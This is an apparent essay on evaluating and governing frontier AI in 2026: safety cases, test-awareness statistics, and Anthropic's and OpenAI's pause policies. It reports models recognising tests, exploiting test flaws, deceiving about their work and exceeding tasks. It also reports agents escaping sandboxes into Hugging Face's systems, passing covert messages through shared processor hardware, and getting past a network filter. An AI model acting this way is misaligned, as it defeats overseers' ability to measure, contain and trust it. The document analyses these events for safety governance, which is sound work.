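By December 2026, OpenAI's leaders were proposing limits that all developers would share. The Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (InfoCom, 2026) says that a company would have to show adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a limit. The limits would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other tests. Perplexity would provide something like a unit of capability. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub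 Pachocki, acknowledged that it is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published perplexity values, because the company calculated them with internal code.

### What a clean record shows

By the 3/n rule, 3,000 test runs without harm would imply a rate of harm below 1 in 1,000, provided the model behaves the same in use as in testing. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment. If a model can recognise a test, its good behaviour in testing is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

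Suppose an observer thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and a safe model passes a test 99 percent of the time. If an unsafe model would pass only 10 percent of the time, a pass raises the observer's confidence that the model is safe from 50 to 91 percent. But if an unsafe model usually recognises the test and passes 95 percent of the time, a pass raises that confidence only to 51 percent. Repeating the test doesn't help much, because a model that recognised it once will probably recognise it again.

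METR found the visible faults of GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring, since a company that catches cheating and concealment would probably also catch something worse. It added that it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR says outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell a better-behaved model from one that hides its faults better. It also wants developers not to train models against their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, because that could teach them to conceal their intentions.

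Wide use can build a much longer record than testing, but even a long record may not rule out serious harm. Suppose people have 100 million conversations with a model and none leads to a disaster. The upper bound on the risk of disaster is then 3 in 100 million per conversation. At 100 million conversations a day, a risk that high would mean about 1,100 disasters a year. Some harms, such as help with planning an attack, might also go unnoticed for a long time.

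A track record also starts again, at least in part, with each new model. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, it relied partly on its earlier finding that models similar to GPT-5 were unlikely to pose certain risks. METR first checked that the developer had made no risky change to the model's architecture, its access to tools or what training rewarded. Downer describes aviation regulators reasoning in much the same way when they approve a new airliner.

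A small change in a model's name does not guarantee this kind of continuity. OpenAI planned to follow GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.1 Astra about a month later, but dropped the release after internal tests. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the new version was more deceptive about what it had done and more likely to go beyond its task without asking. The good points of the old model's record did not carry over, though the tests caught the problem before release.

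Limited use can reveal failures that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that employees trying out a model built for long tasks saw kinds of failure that existing tests had not covered. The company withdrew the model, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. This follows van de Poel's advice to scale up gradually, which works as long as the first failures are small enough to recover from.

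### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Fortune (2026), the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated.

The test was safe only if the environment was isolated, and it wasn't isolated enough. People had anticipated this kind of failure, since preventing escape is the purpose of a sandbox, and METR had reported weeks earlier that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in its tests. The case is closer to the Hyatt walkways, where the profession knew about the danger but people failed to check one particular connection, than to Tacoma Narrows, where nobody had thought of the twisting.

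Testing how dangerous an AI model is differs from testing a wing, because the test can cause the harm it was designed to measure. When Boeing bent the 777's wings until they broke, the pieces stayed in the building. An AI developer who wants to know how dangerous a model is has to let it try dangerous things, and the effects could spread beyond the test.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concludes that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone. The company now combines it with monitoring and with alignment, which means training a model to act as people intend. On October 1, it resumed training its most capable models without access to the live internet, and it uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out of the sandbox. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, these teams escaped from several of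 the virtual machines that isolated them. Some also passed messages to each other through a shared part of a processor. OpenAI reported or fixed the flaws and added checks to its monitoring.

These searches improve the sandbox, but they don't show how many ways out remain. The layers may also share a cause of failure, like the two generators with one fuel tank. Greater capability may make a model better at escaping a sandbox, misleading a monitor and seeming well trained.

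### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For a sandbox, the main claim might be that a model can't reach the internet. The argument would be that there are only five routes out and that each is blocked, and the evidence would be test results for each route. This structure helps a reviewer see which claim to question most closely, in this case that there are only five routes.

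The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Engineers now also write them for cars, healthcare systems and high-rise buildings. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or release.

Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" and left out much of the method. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design, and update it until the system goes out of use. AI safety cases are mostly about whether a finished model is safe to release, and rely on testers having found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of the decisions engineers made while designing it, and that firing birds into it is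 only one of many checks. They also found an AI safety case that claimed a system posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack and cited evidence without explaining how it supported the claim. A safety case written this way can become what safety engineers call paper safety, a document that only confirms a decision somebody has already made.

Their criticism is fair about most of the examples they discuss, but a little hard on the 2024 proposal, which covered design and training as well as release. AI developers choose the training data and rewards, but they have much less control over what a model learns from them than an aircraft engineer has over the shape of a turbine blade, so they may have to rely more on testing the finished product.

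In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. This kind of training has a model try tasks and reinforces whatever behavior scores well, which can include cheating. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called these an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

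Several of its guidelines address weaknesses that the July intrusion and METR's tests had exposed. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of them:

- track whether models recognise that they are under test, and set levels at which this blocks further training
- keep records of agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter later
- have monitors pause a training run automatically before it causes harm

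The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they leave out release, the stage that most earlier AI safety cases were about. By November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use, and from there to the public. Its advisory group may examine these decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them. A British nuclear operator, by contrast, has to satisfy a government regulator, which can refuse permission.

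Barrett and colleagues add that a good document no longer proves that anybody understands the system, because people under time pressure can have AI write it. They suggest testing the person who makes the decision, for example by asking them to predict how the decision would change under a different plan, or to imagine that the decision has turned out badly six months later and explain what they misjudged. Barrett and colleagues have designed such tests but have not yet tried them on anyone.

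### MIRI's charge of unreasonable confidence

Collman and colleagues object to AI companies' safety policies as a whole. They examined documents from 2023 to 2025 by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found that none specified how much risk would remain after the safeguards or how much would be acceptable. They write that a failed bridge can't kill a billion people, yet AI developers, who themselves talk about human extinction, ask for less evidence than bridge builders do.

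They also argue that the companies treat a test result as the most a model can do, when it is the least. A model that completes a dangerous task has the ability, but one that fails might still succeed with a better prompt or more tools, or might have underperformed on purpose. The "cannot rule out" rule partly answers this, because it can apply before a model succeeds. But it still depends on testers suspecting the right ability.

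The hardest criticism to answer is that AI companies' safety policies leave out some dangers. Anthropic promised in its policy to make a convincing case that no unexamined threat posed a substantial risk, but it left highly persuasive models out of the same policy because it did not yet understand them well enough. OpenAI's 2025 framework gives priority to risks that are, among other things, measurable, and puts deliberate underperformance and the undermining of safeguards in a separate group for further research. The first Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which collapsed, would have passed a check limited to the failure modes that engineers had good formulas for.

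Collman and colleagues want each company to publish a probability of catastrophe that includes unknown causes, even if the number is a guess. Similarly, Anthropic wrote in 2024 that a safety case should ideally bound the probability of catastrophe, though it thought a mathematical guarantee was probably infeasible.

The best reply is that engineers built safely for a long time without such numbers. Nobody derived the aircraft factor of 1.5 from a probability, and Doorn and Hansson defend safety factors as protection against dangers whose probability nobody can meaningfully estimate. A made-up figure can also mislead, as NASA's estimate of 1 in 100,000 for losing a shuttle did. On this view, a company should be judged by whether it stops when it can't show that its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI says that it will slow or stop work on such systems and has done so before, and the decision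 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra supports that claim.

But the aircraft factor lasted because thousands of aircraft flew with it, and engineers learned from crashes where it fell short. That kind of correction needs failures that people survive and can study. The shuttle estimate also supports Collman and colleagues in one respect. Because NASA's managers had given a number, Feynman could show that it was far too low. Nobody can do this with a policy that states only that the remaining risk is acceptable. A published range, with the reasons for it, would give critics something to check without implying that the estimate is exact.

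Collman and colleagues are themselves very confident that, with present knowledge, creating superintelligence would most likely end in disaster. Barrett and colleagues examined a similar argument from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. They divided the argument into four claims: present methods can produce superintelligence, it would not share human aims, it could overpower people, and the first fatal failure would leave no second try. They suspected that nobody could dismiss every serious objection to these claims. If each claim had a 90 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, all four would have about a 66 percent chance of being true. At 70 percent each, the chance would be about 24 percent. On level 4 nobody has the evidence to choose between those figures, but both are far above the risk that regulators accept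 from an airliner or a nuclear reactor.

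## Releasing, slowing or stopping powerful AI under uncertainty

AI developers and governments have to decide whether to keep building more powerful systems before anyone can show how dangerous those systems will be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the evidence dilemma. Models become more powerful every few months, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may commit itself to rules that don't work, and one that waits for firm evidence may act too late to prevent harm. The chemists who warned about CFCs had a similar problem, but the chemicals they studied stayed the same while they collected data.

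### Five answers

OpenAI wants to release systems in steps and learn from their use. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company explained that it once expected AI as capable as people to arrive in a single leap. It therefore treated early systems with great caution and at first held back GPT-2, a 2019 text generator that is weak by present standards. It now expects to see a series of gradually more capable systems and to learn from each how to make the next one safe.

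In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that hospitals, firms and governments change slowly even when models improve quickly, which gives people time to notice problems. They want society to become more resilient, or better able to absorb harm and recover from it. They oppose confining powerful models to a few companies because that would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

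Others want developers to slow down together. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" (July 2026) and the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" (September 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, both argue for this. According to the news agency ANI, Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working within each company, agreement among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

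In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international treaty to halt work towards superintelligence, because they think nobody has the science to make it safe. They suggest that nobody should be allowed to run more than about eight of the best 2024 AI chips without international monitoring.

US President Donald Trump rejects a slowdown. In September 2026 he said the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes".

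### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic has made the clearest use in AI of the argument that refusing is also a choice. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, on February 24, 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while the others went on, the world might be less safe than if nobody had paused, because the danger to society depends on what all developers do. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

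The policy now separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could help a well-funded team create a new biological weapon worse than COVID-19, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its existing ones. It recommends that the industry go further and protect such models well enough to stop very capable attackers from stealing them, but does not promise to do this alone.

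Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations involving what it calls a highly capable model. In the first, it has such a model or will very soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it will wait until its own protections are as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race in which some competitors are careless, which is the situation that most worries people.

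The promise also depends on a definition that Anthropic revised twice in under five months and admitted had proved hard to put into practice. In February, a highly capable model was one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, replaced this with either of two tests. The company's models must be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or the pace of AI progress must double for reasons that probably include AI's own contribution. The second test would not be met if AI's help only made up for a slowdown elsewhere.

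In April Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, and called this mostly a clarification. A pause now looks more likely than it did from the February text, but Anthropic would still make the decision.

### Karnofsky's grey zone

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that a company can spend a long time unable to show whether a risk is low or high. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that its models would not help people produce biological or chemical weapons. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

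Karnofsky thinks a company that paused in this grey zone would mostly look as if it were raising a false alarm. The old policy also seemed to require Anthropic to protect sufficiently dangerous models from theft by foreign governments, and its leaders thought models could become that dangerous within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting models so severely that the effect would be much the same.

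Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, add that the old policy gave the company's staff a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since admitting it could force the company to stop. NASA had a similar problem with the shuttle's seals, since calling the erosion a failure would have meant grounding the fleet.

Karnofsky also gives evidence that a binding promise can work, at least when engineers can see how to keep it. He believes the old policy made Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with weapons, because many departments had to cooperate to meet a public standard. He would still not rule out Anthropic pausing alone to sound the alarm, if the evidence and the politics were right.

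### Each developer can make the same argument

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that pointing to the other companies will become "a basically universal excuse to go forward". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. Two competitors were therefore already giving the same reason.

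Suppose three developers each think they are the careful one. If all of them continue, the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent. If one stops alone, the risk rises to 11 percent, because the careless ones take the lead. If all three stop, it falls to 2 percent. Each developer correctly concludes that stopping alone would raise the risk, so all three continue, and the risk stays at 10 percent.

The argument about refusal was simpler at the level crossing, because the old crossing kills two people a year whatever the railway says about its plans. Anthropic wants to continue developing powerful AI to avoid harm from competitors, who are watching what it does. If it announces that stopping alone is pointless, they have more reason to continue.

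The old policy also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach a dangerous level without equivalent ones. As Williams and Freund describe the change, Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and might weaken them if others were careless, but it now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund worry that some of the eleven other companies with similar policies will weaken theirs as well, without adding the public risk reports that Anthropic introduced at the same time.

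They nevertheless came to view the change more favourably. A company that leaves a promise in place when it can't fulfil it may end up using the escape clause, and would then be tempted to claim that its own contribution to the danger was small. They would rather the company drop the promise and explain why. But they think that if Anthropic believes only common rules can solve the problem, it should campaign harder for such rules.

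Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, agrees that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding, and he thinks the company should answer for breaking its word. The objection is practical as well as moral, because any agreement among developers to slow down depends on their believing each other's promises, and Anthropic has made its own harder to believe.

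### Whether anyone survives the first large failure

OpenAI's method of releasing AI in steps depends on early failures being small enough to learn from. The resilience approach that Narayanan and Kapoor propose also depends on this, because a society has to survive a shock to recover from it.

Yudkowsky and Soares think people will get no second chance after the failure that matters. They compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground for years, but once it is in flight they cannot reach it to repair a part that behaves differently in space. Similarly, people can test an AI system while it is too weak to overpower them, but they cannot safely find out how it will behave once it is strong enough.

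The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 is evidence for learning in steps, because people survived it, investigated it and changed their safeguards. But it gives little evidence about whether they could do the same after a failure by a much more capable system, just as tests on the ground give limited evidence about whether a probe will work in space.

Karnofsky values small safety improvements more than Yudkowsky and Soares do, because he rejects their view that disaster is nearly certain unless safety measures become dramatically better than anyone now plans. A new safeguard is well worth having if it lowers the risk of disaster from 20 percent to 18, but if it only lowers the risk from 99 percent to 98.9, effort is better spent on stopping AI development. Policies like Anthropic's make much more sense in the first case, and no experiment can establish which case is real.

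Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, criticises developers for planning almost entirely to prevent failures. Even prevention that works 99 percent of the time will let some failures through, and developers have few shared plans for responding to them. A better response would let people survive more kinds of failure, though it would not help against one that leaves nobody to respond.

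### What delay costs and what it teaches

Delaying more capable AI means losing the good it would have done in the meantime. Suppose it would lead to medicines that prevent a million deaths a year. A one-year delay would then result in a million more deaths. With eight billion people alive, lowering the chance of human extinction by 1 in 8,000 would also save a million lives on average. By this count, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000, even if future generations are given no weight.

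Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent would need the delay to lower it by only about one-eightieth of a percentage point. If they thought extinction practically impossible, they would see no benefit to offset the million deaths. And if Anthropic is right that a pause by careful developers lets careless ones take the lead, a badly designed delay could cause the million deaths and also raise the risk of extinction.

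If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that institutions adopt new technology slowly, a year's delay in building stronger models might cause fewer deaths than this, because hospitals would not have used most of the new abilities in that year anyway. But slow adoption would also give people more time to deal with the dangers, so the delay would be less useful.

As with the untested barrier, waiting is worth more if people learn something from it. Karnofsky's nine months and randomised trial did not settle how dangerous Anthropic's models were, which suggests that time alone is not enough. But that was one question about one kind of harm, and the models kept improving while researchers studied it. Researchers might make more progress with a system that stayed the same.

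A pause would also give institutions time to catch up. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares their pace to that of Treebeard, the slow, tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings*. Ziosi and colleagues note that most risk-management standards for AI were written for systems with narrow uses, before general models existed, so standards writers still have much work to do.

OpenAI would reply that researchers learn most from the systems they are trying to make safe, and cannot study a model that nobody has built. Some developers also hope to have AI do much of the safety research. Barrett and colleagues question that plan unless it also leaves people with enough understanding to make the decisions themselves. A proof of safety that no person can follow would barely help the people in charge decide.

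### Whether competitors would also wait

In the example of the three developers, stopping alone raises the risk from 10 to 11 percent, but it may persuade the others to follow. If they follow with probability q, the expected risk is 2q + 11(1 − q) percent, which is below 10 percent whenever q is more than one in nine. So even someone who accepts that a lone pause is dangerous could favour trying one if it had a fair chance of spreading. If a lone pause raised the risk to 14 percent instead, q would have to be more than one in three.

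Karnofsky's argument about crying wolf amounts to saying that q is low. Williams and Freund think that a real pause would have been a credible sign of serious danger, and that it could have pushed others to act. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* adds that the heads of AI companies help create political will by what they tell the public.

Later events give some evidence that competitors would really wait. In February, Karnofsky thought there was little political will for slowing down. By September, Amodei had called for a slowdown, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he agreed that the frontier needed pacing. The evidence is weak because neither man stopped his company's work as a result, and the US president did not change his position.

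Uncertainty about where the danger begins makes cooperation harder. Mengesha points to experiments in which players must together pay enough to avoid a disaster. Suppose ten players will each lose £20 unless the group pays £100. If the other nine have each paid £10, the tenth can save £20 by paying £10, and probably will. Now suppose the amount needed could be anything from £50 to £150. One more pound lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth £2 to the group but only 20p to the player who pays it, so each player does better by keeping the pound.

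Mengesha writes that cooperation collapses when players are unsure either where the threshold is or how bad it would be to cross it. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found in a 2012 experiment that only doubt about where the threshold is had this effect. For AI, that would mean developers could disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be and still cooperate, as long as they agreed on the capability level at which to stop. Nobody can yet measure that level well, as METR's three very different results for one model showed.

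### Policies for more than one future

People who cannot agree on a forecast may still agree on a policy. Mengesha recommends robust decision making, in which analysts test each policy in hundreds of possible futures and look for one that does tolerably well in most of them. One common measure is regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best policy for that future.

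This invented example has only three futures. The numbers stand for harm, so lower is better.

| | Small failures come first | No warning, competitors keep an agreement | No warning, competitors cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release in steps | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Stop by treaty | 30 | 30 | 110 |
| Pause at agreed warning signs | 10 | 50 | 90 |

Releasing in steps is best if small failures come first, but its regret is 70 if there is no warning and competitors would have kept an agreement. The greatest regret is 25 for stopping and 20 for pausing at agreed warning signs, so pausing is slightly better by this measure. But if the 50 in the table were 60, the greatest regret for pausing would be 30, and stopping would be better. The method replaces arguments about how likely each future is with arguments about how bad each outcome would be, which may be no easier to settle.

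Mengesha also proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and governments would file plans for specific emergencies. For example, each could state what it would do if a model copied itself to computers outside its developer's control. They could also put up money that they would lose if they failed to act as promised. A developer deciding whether to pause could then look up what its competitors had said they would do.

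### Who may decide for everyone else

An AI catastrophe could affect people in every country, but hardly any of them have a say in what a developer does. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and another senior employee decide whether the risks are acceptable. If their case for accepting the risks depends heavily on the dangers that other developers create anyway, the board and a separate trust must also approve it. The policy requires outside review only when a model is highly capable and the company has removed important information from its public report. Since April, the trust has also been able to ask for an outside review.

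These checks are better than none, but they are far from the democratic approval that van de Poel asks for. One commenter on Karnofsky's essay also objected that he and Amodei stand to become billionaires, and that the other commenters had ignored this conflict of interest.

Governments have a better claim to decide, but no government represents everyone exposed. People in other countries would share the consequences of Trump's decisions but had no vote in his election. A treaty to stop powerful AI would have the approval of many governments, yet Yudkowsky and Soares accept that its members might have to destroy a data centre in a country that refused to join. Stopping could also make people who are ill now wait longer for a cure, which they have not agreed to do.

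### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. At the end of August, Anthropic reported that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

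OpenAI paused work again in September. By its own account, an agent in a training run got past a network filter on September 20 and asked an outside chatbot a question. By September 25, the company had said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed training them on October 1 but canceled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI stopped more than once without any agreement from its competitors and is still one of the leaders, which disproves the simplest claim, that a leading developer cannot stop at all without falling behind. But the pauses were short. If competitors' abilities double every four months by some measure, they will grow by about 8 percent during a two-week pause and 64-fold during a two-year one. Karnofsky objected to a pause that could last years, which nobody has tried.

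OpenAI also had a definite fault to repair in September, and could resume once it had better controls. A company in the grey zone has no such fault and may not know what result would allow it to start again. Thezvi promised to admit publicly that he was wrong about Anthropic if it paused for a long time and lost a lot by doing so. Several weeks without some of its training environments probably falls short of that, although it shows that the company will give up some progress for safety when its policy doesn't force it to.

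Developers have agreed to much weaker measures than a common pace. On September 29, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a legally unenforceable accord on internal controls and outside auditors. By December, OpenAI's leaders were proposing shared limits, which would go further, but the companies would first need a measure of capability that they could all check.
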